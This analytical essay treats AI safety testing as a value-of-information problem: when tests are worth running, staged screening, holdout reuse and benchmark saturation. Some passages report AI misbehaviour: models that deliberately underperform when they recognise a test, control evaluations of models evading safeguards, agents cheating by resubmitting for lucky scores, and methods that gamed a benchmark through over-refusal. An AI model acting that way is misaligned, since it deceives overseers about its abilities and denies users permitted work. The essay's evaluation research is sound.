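In an invented example, a developer is about to release a model that may have a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing it without a safeguard causes a loss of 100. Adding the safeguard causes a loss of 5, and we assume for simplicity that it prevents the whole loss of 100. The break-even probability that the model has the capability is therefore 5/100, or 5%. The developer should add the safeguard if the probability is higher than that, because the expected loss it prevents is then more than 5.

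The developer can first run a test that gives a positive result for 90% of models that have the capability (a sensitivity of 0.9) and a negative result for 80% of those that don't (a specificity of 0.8). Suppose the risk before testing (the prior) is 10%. Without the test, the developer would use the safeguard, because the expected loss is 5 with it and 10 without it.

The test has a 27% chance of a positive result, with 9 percentage points from true alarms and 18 from false ones. A positive result raises the risk to 33%, and the developer adds the safeguard at a cost of 5. A negative result lowers the risk to 1.4%, and the developer releases the model without the safeguard, at an expected loss of 1.37. The expected loss with the test is therefore 0.27 × 5 + 0.73 × 1.37 = 2.35. Without the test it is 5, so the test is worth 2.65 before subtracting its own cost.

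The same test has a very different value at other priors:

| Risk before the test | Risk after a positive | Risk after a negative | Value before the test's cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 2% | 8.4% | 0.3% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 19% | 0.7% | 3.33 |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% | 2.65 |
| 20% | 53% | 3.0% | 1.30 |
| 50% | 82% | 11% | 0 |

If the risk before the test is 0.1%, even a positive result leaves it far below 5%, so the developer would skip the safeguard either way. If the risk before the test is 50%, a negative result still leaves it at 11%, so the developer would add the safeguard either way. The result wouldn't change the decision in either case, so the developer would gain nothing by paying for the test.

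The test's effect also depends on whether the prior is above or below the break-even point of 5%. Below it, the test prevents harm by catching dangerous models that the developer would otherwise have released unprotected. Above it, the developer would have protected every model without the test, so testing saves money on safeguards but makes harm slightly more likely. At a prior of 10%, for example, testing creates a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model unprotected. The savings may justify that risk, but a developer should not describe such a test as making the release safer.

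No test can be worth more than a perfect one. At a prior of 10%, perfect information would cut the expected loss from 5 to 0.5, so the most any test can be worth is 4.5. At 50% the limit is 2.5, so a more accurate test could still be worth running. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) uses the same limit to decide whether a company should fund an AI pilot, then separately calculates how much the company could learn from the particular pilot. The second step matters because a pilot may measure the wrong thing. For example, a company that runs a system in the background without acting on its outputs can count errors but learns nothing about the benefits.

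*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that, in theory, a free test can never do harm, because the decision-maker can ignore the result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cautions that, in practice, people may misread a result or give it too much weight. For example, if a manager treats every negative as an all-clear when the prior is 50%, a free test raises the expected loss from 5 to 7.75.

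People can also gather too little information. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people assessed candidates and could choose how much to learn about each. In a quarter of cases they chose to learn nothing, well short of the calculated optimum. The experiment involved human candidates and small sums, so it is only loosely relevant to AI developers.

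### How earlier results change which tests are worth running

The test in the example can be worth running only when the prior is between about 1.2% and 30%, and this range narrows as the test's cost rises. At a cost of 3, the range is about 4.6% to 7.4%. Above a cost of 3.33, the test is not worth running at any prior.

An earlier result can move a risk out of this range. If the prior risk is 10%, a positive result raises it to 33%. Repeating the test is then worth nothing, because a negative second result would still leave the risk at 5.9%. A negative first result lowers the risk to 1.4%, and a second run is then worth only about 0.2. Both values assume that the two runs' errors are independent, which is optimistic for the same test on the same model. Either way, the evaluator would usually do better to spend the money on a different risk.

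Results can also move a risk into the range where a further test has value. Suppose evaluators put the chance of a dangerous cyber capability at 0.1%, and the model then does surprisingly well on an ordinary programming test. If they raise their estimate to 3%, the value of the cyber test rises from zero to 1.6. This is an example of the test-plan loop described earlier.

The value of a further test can change when the decision changes, even if the evidence stays the same. Srivastava gives an invented example of an AI system that handles refunds, where 1% of cases are unsafe attempts and each one that gets through costs $200. The company accepts losses of up to $300,000 a year. In a pilot of 300 cases a day, the expected annual loss would be $219,000 even if reviewers caught no unsafe attempts. At 1,644 cases a day, they must catch about 75%, and the planned level of review would catch about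 31%. A test of the reviewers would not have affected the decision to run the pilot, but it could determine whether the company expands.

Valuing one test at a time can miss the value of a sequence. At a prior of 1%, a positive result raises the risk to only 4.3%, so the test looks worthless. But the developer could repeat the test after a positive and add the safeguard only if both are positive. Again assuming independent errors, two positives raise the risk to 17%, and this plan is worth 0.57 before testing costs. *Search as Computation Allocation* distinguishes between the value of a single step and its value including the later steps it makes possible. A screening test often has value only because of those later steps, since nobody would make a release decision on its result alone.

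A clean result lowers a risk more when the harm would appear often in testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a dangerous model with an acceptable one that produces harmful outputs half as often. If the dangerous model would fail on one prompt in 100, Kaur's formula implies that a clean result on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public safety benchmark, cuts a 10% risk to 0.8%, and the developer in the example could drop the safeguard. If it would fail on one in 1,000, the same result cuts the risk only to 7.9%, and the safeguard has to stay. In that case, reaching the 5% break-even point would take about 1,500 clean prompts. It would take about 150,000 if the dangerous model fails on one in 100,000.

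A larger benchmark is therefore a poor way to investigate rare harms. Kaur instead proposes a test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to 1.2%. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Estimating these rates for a real campaign would require models that evaluators already know to be dangerous or acceptable.

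### When to test

Developers can also use these numbers to help decide when to test. An early test usually has lower sensitivity because the model is unfinished. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may learn little from a benchmark before fine-tuning. Suppose an early version of the test has sensitivity 0.6 and the same specificity, 0.8. At a prior of 10%, a negative result leaves a risk of 5.3%. This is just above the 5% break-even point, so the early test alone cannot justify dropping the safeguard. A positive result also leads to the safeguard, so the early test has no value for the release decision.

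The early test can still be worth something for decisions made before the later test. Suppose the developer plans to run the more accurate test later, and the safeguard costs 3 if the developer starts building now and 5 if the developer waits until release. After an early positive, the risk is 25% and waiting for the later test has an expected loss of 4.4, so it is better to spend 3 now. After an early negative, waiting has an expected loss of only 1.7, so the developer should wait. The early test lowers the overall expected loss from 2.35 to 2.02, so it is worth 0.33.

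The early test has value here only because the safeguard is cheaper early. If the safeguard cost 5 at both dates, the developer would wait whatever the early result was, and the early test would again be worth nothing. Early tests make most sense where a change becomes much more expensive later, as removing data does after training, or where a safeguard takes months to build. It helps to ask what the developer would do differently next week if the result were positive. The forecasting studies discussed later measure how accurate early tests are.

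Developers already test early to give themselves time to prepare, as with the alert thresholds described earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the margin below the dangerous level a safety buffer, measured in months or in effective compute. A false alarm then leads to some unnecessary preparation, while after a missed warning the model could reach the dangerous level with no safeguard in place.

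Early knowledge also goes out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause development for safety research. An earlier pause protects more of the development that follows, but what researchers learn may lose much of its value by the time a later model is built. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early knowledge would have lost its value. Something similar is probably true of testing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, suggests that pilots can be valuable if they produce knowledge that carries over to other systems. For example, a reusable test of whether a system leaks customer records should stay useful longer than one model's score on it.

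In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) look at how late a warning might come. They put all dangers on one scale of severity and give the tests a detection rate at each level. If the rate is *k* and the model is *d* units past a danger threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is e^(−*kd*). In one scenario with fairly weak tests, the chance of a miss is just under 10% when the model is five units past the threshold. If testing becomes sparse from one unit past the threshold, that chance rises to 40%.

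Bova and colleagues then consider how to divide a limited budget. If evaluators test only for dangers close to the level they have already found, and are unsure how fast models are improving, they increasingly underestimate the danger. If they test only for the threshold, they do not see the trend towards it and may have no time to prepare. The group recommends dividing each period's budget between the two kinds of test. It also finds that starting late is expensive, because evaluators must build the same tests in less time and with less idea of where to aim them.

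The recommendation is plausible, but it rests on illustrative numbers. The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that evaluators know how sensitive their tests are at each level. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that detection rates would be difficult to infer from them.

### Staged testing and missed cases

Testing in stages, as in the Frontier Model Forum's sequence, can save a lot of money. Suppose a developer has 20 models and three tests, which cost 1, 10 and 100 per model. Running all three on every model costs 20 × 111 = 2,220. If the developer runs the first test on all 20 models, the second on four and the third on one, the total is 20 + 40 + 100 = 160, which is 93% less.

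The saving comes with more missed cases. If each of the three stages independently catches 90% of the dangerous models that reach it, the full sequence catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. A sequence of good tests can therefore catch considerably fewer dangerous models than any one of them would alone, because a model escapes if any stage misses it.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the cost of a miss. Suppose exactly one of the 20 models is dangerous. Giving every model only the most expensive test would cost 2,000 and catch the dangerous one 90% of the time. Staging saves 1,840 but raises the chance of a miss from 10% to 27%, so it is the better plan only if a miss costs less than about 10,800, or 108 times the price of the most expensive test. Staging is an easy choice if the risk is a chatbot that sometimes gives poor restaurant advice, but missing a model that helps with biological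 weapons could easily cost more than 10,800.

The cheapest remedy is usually to make the first stage less strict. Suppose the developer passes eight models to the next stage instead of four, and this raises the first stage's catch rate to 99%. If only one model still goes to the final test, the total cost rises from 160 to 200 and the overall catch rate from 73% to 80%. A cheap first test should produce many false alarms, because later tests can correct them but are never run on the models that the first test wrongly clears.

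The 73% figure also assumes that the stages make independent errors. If all three tests miss the same 10% of dangerous models, the sequence catches 90%. If each test misses different models, it catches only 70%. Shared errors are therefore fairly harmless when a model must fail every stage before the developer acts, but much worse when a developer adds a second test to catch what the first missed, because both may miss the same model. For example, both could miss a model that deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test.

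*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies a related problem, in which several AI reviewers vote on whether to accept something and their errors may be correlated to different degrees for good and bad cases. The strictness of the voting rule depends on how common bad cases are and on how the harm of accepting one compares with the harm of rejecting a good one. The same two quantities should determine how many models a screening test sends on for further testing.

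Another approach is to choose an acceptable rate of missed errors, then minimise the cost. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method for deciding which of an AI system's decisions an expert should review. It keeps the share of errors that escape review below a chosen limit, plus a small term that shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The method needs no assumptions about the data, but it assumes that the expert is always right and that every review costs the same. It is better suited to a system that makes thousands of decisions than to a developer that releases a handful of models a year.

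### Applications to AI evaluation

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 calculate the value of information for AI tests. Srivastava's is one of the clearest examples, but its business cases are all synthetic. Most recent work on efficient testing aims to measure a score precisely with fewer resources, which only partly overlaps with making a better decision.

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop tool stops an evaluation once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. Pilditch (2026) reports in *Knowing When to Stop* that it would have cut 57% to 97% of planned trials in nine test settings. A precise estimate does not always settle a decision, however. Suppose a developer will act if a model succeeds on more than 20% of tasks. An estimate of 50% to 70% is imprecise, but it is enough for the developer to decide to act. An estimate of 18% to 22% is precise enough for optstop to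 stop at the setting Pilditch used, but the developer still does not know whether to act.

The tool makes some allowance for what is at stake. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop requires more data before it stops. Its developers explain that one rare success can be the whole point of a test. This precaution is sensible, but the rule is the same whether the rare success is a harmless trick or a working cyberattack.

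A rule that stops testing only once the decision is clear can exhaust the budget first. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested models for unequal treatment of groups and found that audits of models close to the legal tolerance often remained inconclusive within a realistic budget. The auditor can reasonably stop at that point if being slightly over the limit does little harm, but if it triggers a ban, the answer may be worth a great many more queries.

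The best numerical example of the value of extra tests comes from outside AI safety. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, ask whether a benchmark result is enough to decide what to do. It isn't if two candidates have the same result but call for different actions. In one exercise, they used predictions of materials' stability to decide whether the materials had a useful electrical property, the band gap. Decisions based on the benchmark alone were wrong 20.3% of the time. Measuring the band gap directly in the unclear cases reduced the error rate to 0.128%.

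Nearly every case was unclear, so this took many measurements. They were worthwhile only if each cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. In a similar exercise on toxic chemicals, the benchmark alone was wrong only 1.19% of the time, and the extra measurement had to cost less than 1.18% as much as a wrong decision. An evaluator could calculate a break-even cost for an AI test in the same way, but would need a record of which past decisions turned out wrong, and hardly any such record exists for dangerous capabilities.

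USC Viterbi's *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (2026) reports Ali Abbas and Gordon Hazen's argument that most people value a test by how much it raises expected utility, when they should use the highest price worth paying for it. The two measures agree in the example above because every unit of loss counts the same. They can differ for a risk-averse organisation, such as one that a loss of 100 would bankrupt.

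### Guessed priors, unpriced losses and unlisted risks

One objection is that the priors are guesses, since nobody has a record of how often new models turn out to help with biological weapons. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defends its own estimates, which are also very uncertain, by arguing that a rough model is usually more helpful than none, as long as people are cautious when the answer depends heavily on its details. Evaluators can err on the side of safety in their estimates, but if they are too pessimistic, they risk raising false alarms and burdening companies needlessly.

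The reply is convincing for some decisions. The main test in the example has some value at any prior from 1.2% to 30%, so a very rough guess is enough to show that it deserves consideration. The early test requires a more precise prior. If the prior were 9% instead of 10%, a negative result would leave a risk of 4.7%, and the developer could drop the safeguard. No one can tell a 9% risk from a 10% risk here, so that difference should not decide whether to drop a safeguard. Audits of language models for unfairness have a similar problem. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) warns that conclusions from a small budget can depend on the auditor's prior assumptions. An evaluator should repeat the calculation with several plausible priors and trust it only if the answer stays the same.

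Severe losses are also hard to quantify. A developer can work with a ratio instead, as Kaur does in deriving the strength of evidence needed for release from the prior odds and the relative severity of the two possible mistakes, but the value of a test still depends heavily on that ratio. If the loss in the example is 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability falls from 5% to 0.05%. The test is then worth nothing at a prior of 10%, because no negative result could justify dropping the safeguard. At a prior of 0.1%, the test is worth 3.0, whereas it was worth nothing with the smaller loss. When losses are very severe, the developer should add safeguards without further testing where the risk is substantial, and spend its testing budget on risks that look unlikely.

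The value of a test also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the public would lose 90 of the 100 and the developer only 10. The developer's break-even probability is then 50%. At a prior of 10%, a positive result raises the estimated risk to only 33%, so the developer would release the model without a safeguard whatever the result. The test is therefore worth nothing to the developer, although it is worth 2.65 to society. This supports outside funding or legal requirements for tests of harms that fall mostly on the public, and more accurate priors would not remove the need for them.

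The third objection seems the strongest. The calculation covers only risks that someone has listed, so an unlisted risk gets no value. Evaluators have good reason to expect such risks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that developers often discover unexpected capabilities and tendencies only after deployment. It gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that benchmarks and evaluations miss risks from using AI in new areas and for new tasks.

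An evaluator can partly answer this by adding an entry for "something else". Suppose past releases suggest a 5% chance of an unlisted fault that would cost 100, and a week of unstructured testing would find half of such faults early enough to fix each one for 5. The week is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 95, or about 2.4, which is close to the value of the formal test at a prior of 10%. This estimate is less reliable than the others because it leaves out faults that no one has noticed, but it is still better than valuing unstructured testing at zero, as the calculation would without the extra entry.

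### Random and open-ended testing

A plan that always chooses the test that looks most valuable can leave a wrong estimate uncorrected. If evaluators believe a risk is 0.1% and so don't test for it, they never learn that it is really 3%. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation, which means choosing the test that looks best on current estimates, and exploration, which means testing to improve those estimates. In the standard example, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and may never find the best one if he always plays the machine that has paid the most so far.

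Random testing helps check the estimates. Suppose a developer has judged 100 risks at 0.1% each. If these judgements are right and the risks are independent, there is about a 10% chance that any of them is real. If the developer runs an expensive test on ten chosen at random and finds that two are real, its low estimates are almost certainly wrong, and many tests it had dismissed are worth running.

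A simulation by Mansouri and Arai also gives some support for choosing tests at random. The benchmark alone settled 45.8% of decisions about the simulated candidates. Adding three measurements chosen at random raised the share to 59.3%, while adding the three with the most uncertain results raised it to only 47.8%. Measurements aimed directly at what the decision still depended on did best, at 70.8%. So random testing is a reasonable choice when evaluators do not know what they are missing, but a targeted test is better when they do. The researchers knew the structure of their simulation, an advantage that an evaluator of a new AI model does not have.

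Random checks are less useful for catching a rare dangerous model that a screening test has wrongly cleared. In the staged example, the first test clears 16 of the 20 models. If one of the 20 is dangerous and the first test misses 10% of dangerous models, a full test of one randomly chosen cleared model has less than a 1% chance of finding it. Estimating the miss rate from such checks could take decades.

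Planting known cases would be faster. Srivastava requires this for controls on business systems and credits each control only with the share of planted unsafe attempts it has been shown to catch. A developer could similarly train some models to have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous capability and run them through the screening test. If the test caught 29 out of 29 such models, the developer could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of models like them. The result might not hold for a model that acquired the capability in some other way.

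Neither random selection from a list nor planted cases will reveal a risk that no one has thought of. That requires open-ended testing, in which skilled people use a model freely and follow up on whatever looks strange. *Audit Me If You Can* points out that red-teamers usually try to find as many failures as they can and do not estimate how common each one is. When a session turns up a striking failure, it is worth writing a proper test for it, because the failure alone is a poor basis for estimating the risk.

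The theory does not give a fixed share of the budget for exploration. In the slot-machine problem, the gambler can explore less as the payouts become clear, because the machines stay the same. But AI models and the tools around them change with every release, so evaluators who stopped exploring would be relying on estimates for models that are no longer in use. A developer could start by reserving perhaps a tenth of the budget for exploration, and raise that share whenever exploration finds serious problems that the planned tests missed.

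## Reused tests: what happens when results steer development

The previous section treated a test's error rates as fixed, but they change once developers act on the scores. In the running example, the test caught 90% of dangerous models, so a negative result lowered a 10% risk to 1.4% and the developer could drop the safeguard. Suppose the developer has since tuned several models against the test, and it now catches only half of the dangerous ones. A negative result then lowers the risk only to 6.5%, which is above the 5% break-even point, so the developer should keep the safeguard. The result looks the same in both cases, so the developer may not realize that it has become weaker evidence.

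### Raising a score without the ability

A benchmark is a small sample of the tasks that evaluators care about, and a model can improve on the sample without improving on the rest. The most innocent cause is adaptive overfitting, in which developers gradually fit a model to a benchmark's quirks, as with the team described earlier that ran the same benchmark every week. This can happen even if nobody on the team sees the questions, because the scores contain information about the answers.

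Leaked answers are a more direct cause. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, reviews how leaks happen. Items from the same source can end up in both the training and the test data, and near copies of test items can get into the training data. A search for identical text misses paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items and also looked for near duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check covers only the data that a team adds itself, and a team that builds on another company's model usually can't find out what that model was trained on.

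Developers can also train on the test task, using thousands of exercises in the same format but no actual test items. A model drilled on multiple-choice biology questions may get better at eliminating wrong options without getting better at planning an experiment. Selective reporting can also inflate scores. If a developer tests twenty versions and publishes only the best score, that score is partly luck, even if the developer measured every version honestly.

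Follow-up tests can partly separate these causes. A score inflated by overfitting, leaks or lucky selection should fall on fresh questions of the same kind. If a score holds up on fresh questions but falls when the same ability is tested in another format, the developer has probably trained the model on the test task. A real gain in ability should remain on both kinds of test.

### How much reuse a hidden test can take

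*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how badly reusing held-out data can mislead, even without a leak. Its simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, so no method could predict them better than chance. The analyst picked attributes that matched the labels in the training data, used the held-out data to confirm the matches, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. When scored on the same held-out data, the classifier's accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%.

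The group's remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the developer and the held-out data:

1. The developer submits a model, and the program scores it on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the model has not overfitted.
3. If they are further apart than a threshold, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold.
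4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The developer learns very little about the held-out data unless a model overfits, so the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When 20 of the attributes carried some information, the analyst could still use Thresholdout to find a good classifier. The simulation used looser settings than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't test the guarantee.

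Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for public competitions such as those on the website Kaggle, where teams submit answers repeatedly and a leaderboard shows their best scores. For each team, the rule works as follows:

1. Start with no best score.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden answers.
3. If it beats the team's best score by more than a fixed margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. This becomes the best score.
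4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a team's best score is 80%. If its next submission scores 80.6%, the leaderboard still shows 80%, and the team can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. If a later submission scores 81.7%, the leaderboard shows 82%. The team gets credit for clear improvements but can't use small fluctuations in its score to guide further changes.

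Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder rule with an attack that takes no skill. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, notes which submissions scored above half, and combines those by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers should score about 61%, by a rough calculation, though they would do no better than chance on other questions. In their simulation, scores on an ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance alone would produce.

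In the worst case, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. The same increase raises the guaranteed limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter. But that guarantee is less useful for small tests. With 1,000 submissions to a 200-question test, about the size of many safety benchmarks, it allows an error of around 33 percentage points, ignoring constants.

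When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to replay 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo competition, the rankings came out almost the same as before, so the rule did no harm. But the competition had seen little overfitting, so the replay doesn't show that the Ladder would have fixed a real problem. The rule is also weaker if a team enters under several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as much.

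### What happened to ImageNet and Chatbot Arena

In practice, reuse has sometimes done less damage than the theory allows. For years, researchers repeatedly tuned models against ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was a standard test of image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%. On CIFAR-10, a test with smaller images, it fell by 3% to 15%.

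However, the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning had mostly overfit models to the old test, each point gained there should have brought less than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the lower scores to slightly harder images, not overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that a reused test can stay reliable partly because researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are already following something like the Ladder.

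The result is more reassuring for comparing models than for applying a fixed threshold. The models stayed in the same order, which is mostly what a relative capability assessment, like the first step in the Frontier Model Forum's sequence, relies on. But their scores changed by more than ten points when the images became slightly harder, which is a problem for a rule that a model is safe below a certain score. The finding may also not apply well to language models, because they learn from huge amounts of web text that can include the test itself.

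Chatbot Arena, a more worrying example, ranks chatbots by asking users to compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could test several private versions of a model before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%.

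Testing several versions privately and reporting only the best score inflates the result. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. If some versions are better than others, picking the top one is still sensible, but the company should collect fresh votes before reporting that version's score. Testing private versions also gives a company the same advantage as using extra accounts in a competition.

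Companies can also train on Arena data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even a limited amount of extra Arena data could raise performance on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. A model that improves this way may really have become better at pleasing Arena's users, but that is narrower than general ability, and a buyer can't tell from the rankings which of the two has improved.

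### When a test runs out of room

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. This can happen without overfitting, simply because models improve. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives two examples that seemed fast at the time. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search, came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark mentioned earlier, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the score of about 79% that human experts achieved with internet access.

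Companies had used both benchmarks to judge biological risk. A low score suggests low risk, because a model that can't pass a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. A high score removes that argument without showing that the model is dangerous, since weapons also require materials, equipment and practical skill. Once dangerous and harmless models all score high, the test can't help tell them apart, however risky a model seemed beforehand.

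A saturated test also can't show how far a model has gone past it. If a test's tasks take a skilled person between a minute and a day, and a model completes nearly all of them, evaluators know that it can handle about a day's work but not whether it could handle a week's or a month's. They also can't measure how fast it is improving. A developer with an alert threshold, like Google DeepMind's, would have no trend to extrapolate when it most needs one.

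Saturation should therefore change what evaluators test next. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the safety argument has to move from what a model cannot do to what it cannot do while closely watched. Evaluators then test the safeguards. They can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, or run a control evaluation, which assumes that the model is trying to get past its safety measures and tests whether it can. The older argument, that a model lacks the ability, no longer works for Astra's cyber skills or for autonomy in Anthropic's models.

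If a good replacement test takes a year to build and each test stays useful for a year, evaluators should start on the replacement when they publish the original. If they wait until scores reach the ceiling, nobody will be able to measure new models for about a year.

### Adding harder questions each round

A common response to saturation is to keep adding questions that current models get wrong, which makes a dynamic benchmark. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) works out how much this can improve models. In its basic design, developers fit a model, annotators find the cases it gets wrong, and the organisers mix those cases into the data for the next round. At the end, the models from all rounds vote on each answer.

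If developers could fit the data perfectly, three rounds would remove all errors, because no two models would make the same mistake and the majority vote would always be right. Real models keep some error rate, ε, in every round. Three rounds then reduce the error of the majority vote to roughly ε², so a 10% error rate would become about 1%, ignoring constants. More rounds may not reduce it much further. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds there are cases where the error stays at or above ε²/8. A model that learns the newest hard cases can fail on older ones that earlier models got right.

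A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times and combines the results. It reduces the error to roughly ε³, or 0.1% in this example, but takes nine rounds of annotation. In simulations of the basic design on CIFAR-10 and on a set of sentence pairs, errors levelled off above zero, although zero error was achievable. Real projects would probably do worse, because the theory assumes that annotators find every kind of mistake. These results concern whether the rounds produce better models, and newly written hard questions could still be useful for measuring models that developers never train on them.

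Wrong answer keys are a problem for both uses. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 of which have the wrong answer marked as correct. A strong model misses those 20 and 10 others, so it scores 97%. If the organisers build the next round from its 30 failures, two thirds of the material will be faulty. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that when the rate of random labels exceeds the model's own error rate, the faulty cases come to make up a substantial share of the benchmark. For the same reason, when a model has a very high score, evaluators should check the questions it still misses by hand before concluding that it lacks some ability.

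### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents run the cycle of training and testing a model. They chose ten faults for which researchers already had benchmarks, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, received scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

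With roughly 150 scored attempts per fault, conditions were close to ideal for overfitting, and Chen and colleagues took several precautions against it. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A monitor read each method's code before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data. Methods also had to pass basic tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

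Chen and colleagues then checked the fixes in three ways:

- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents could not read it or see its scores. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults.
- **Open-ended audits.** They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and holds conversations with another to bring out bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length.
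- **Larger models.** The same methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The Petri audits are the cleanest evidence of the three because Chen and colleagues did not use them to select anything in this part of the study. They did use the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a fully independent test of the chosen method. For some faults, the hidden benchmark was also just a different part of a benchmark that the agents had been trying to raise their scores on.

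They also had teams of agents each work on a single benchmark instead of a variety. One team worked on a prompt-injection benchmark (prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads), and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks they had not worked on. This is probably the clearest recent example of gains limited to the benchmark used in development.

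Some of the gains came from models refusing more requests. On HarmBench, one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed a check on over-refusal. Without that check, the agents would have picked a less useful model because it scored higher on the benchmark.

Further gains on a benchmark may also bring smaller and smaller improvements in safety. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in a Petri audit, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the benchmark rankings scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The winner's higher benchmark score therefore came with no visible benefit in the audit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two faults, and they offer other explanations, such as small models having little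 room left to improve. If the pattern holds, a team could stop earlier, which would save computing and preserve the value of its tests.

The claim that the fixes largely preserved other abilities deserves some caution. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to reject a method for a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

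In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agent was optimizing the Petri score in this trial, so that score is no longer an independent check.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. This is selective reporting by an AI system, and a rule like the Ladder would make it less rewarding. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported involved cheating.

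The study shows that agents can repair faults people already know how to measure, at least in small models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns work that is hard to check, where convincing results could still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided that kind of work, and they acknowledge that their agents have no score to improve if a fault has no benchmark. They also didn't test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

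### What the remedies cost

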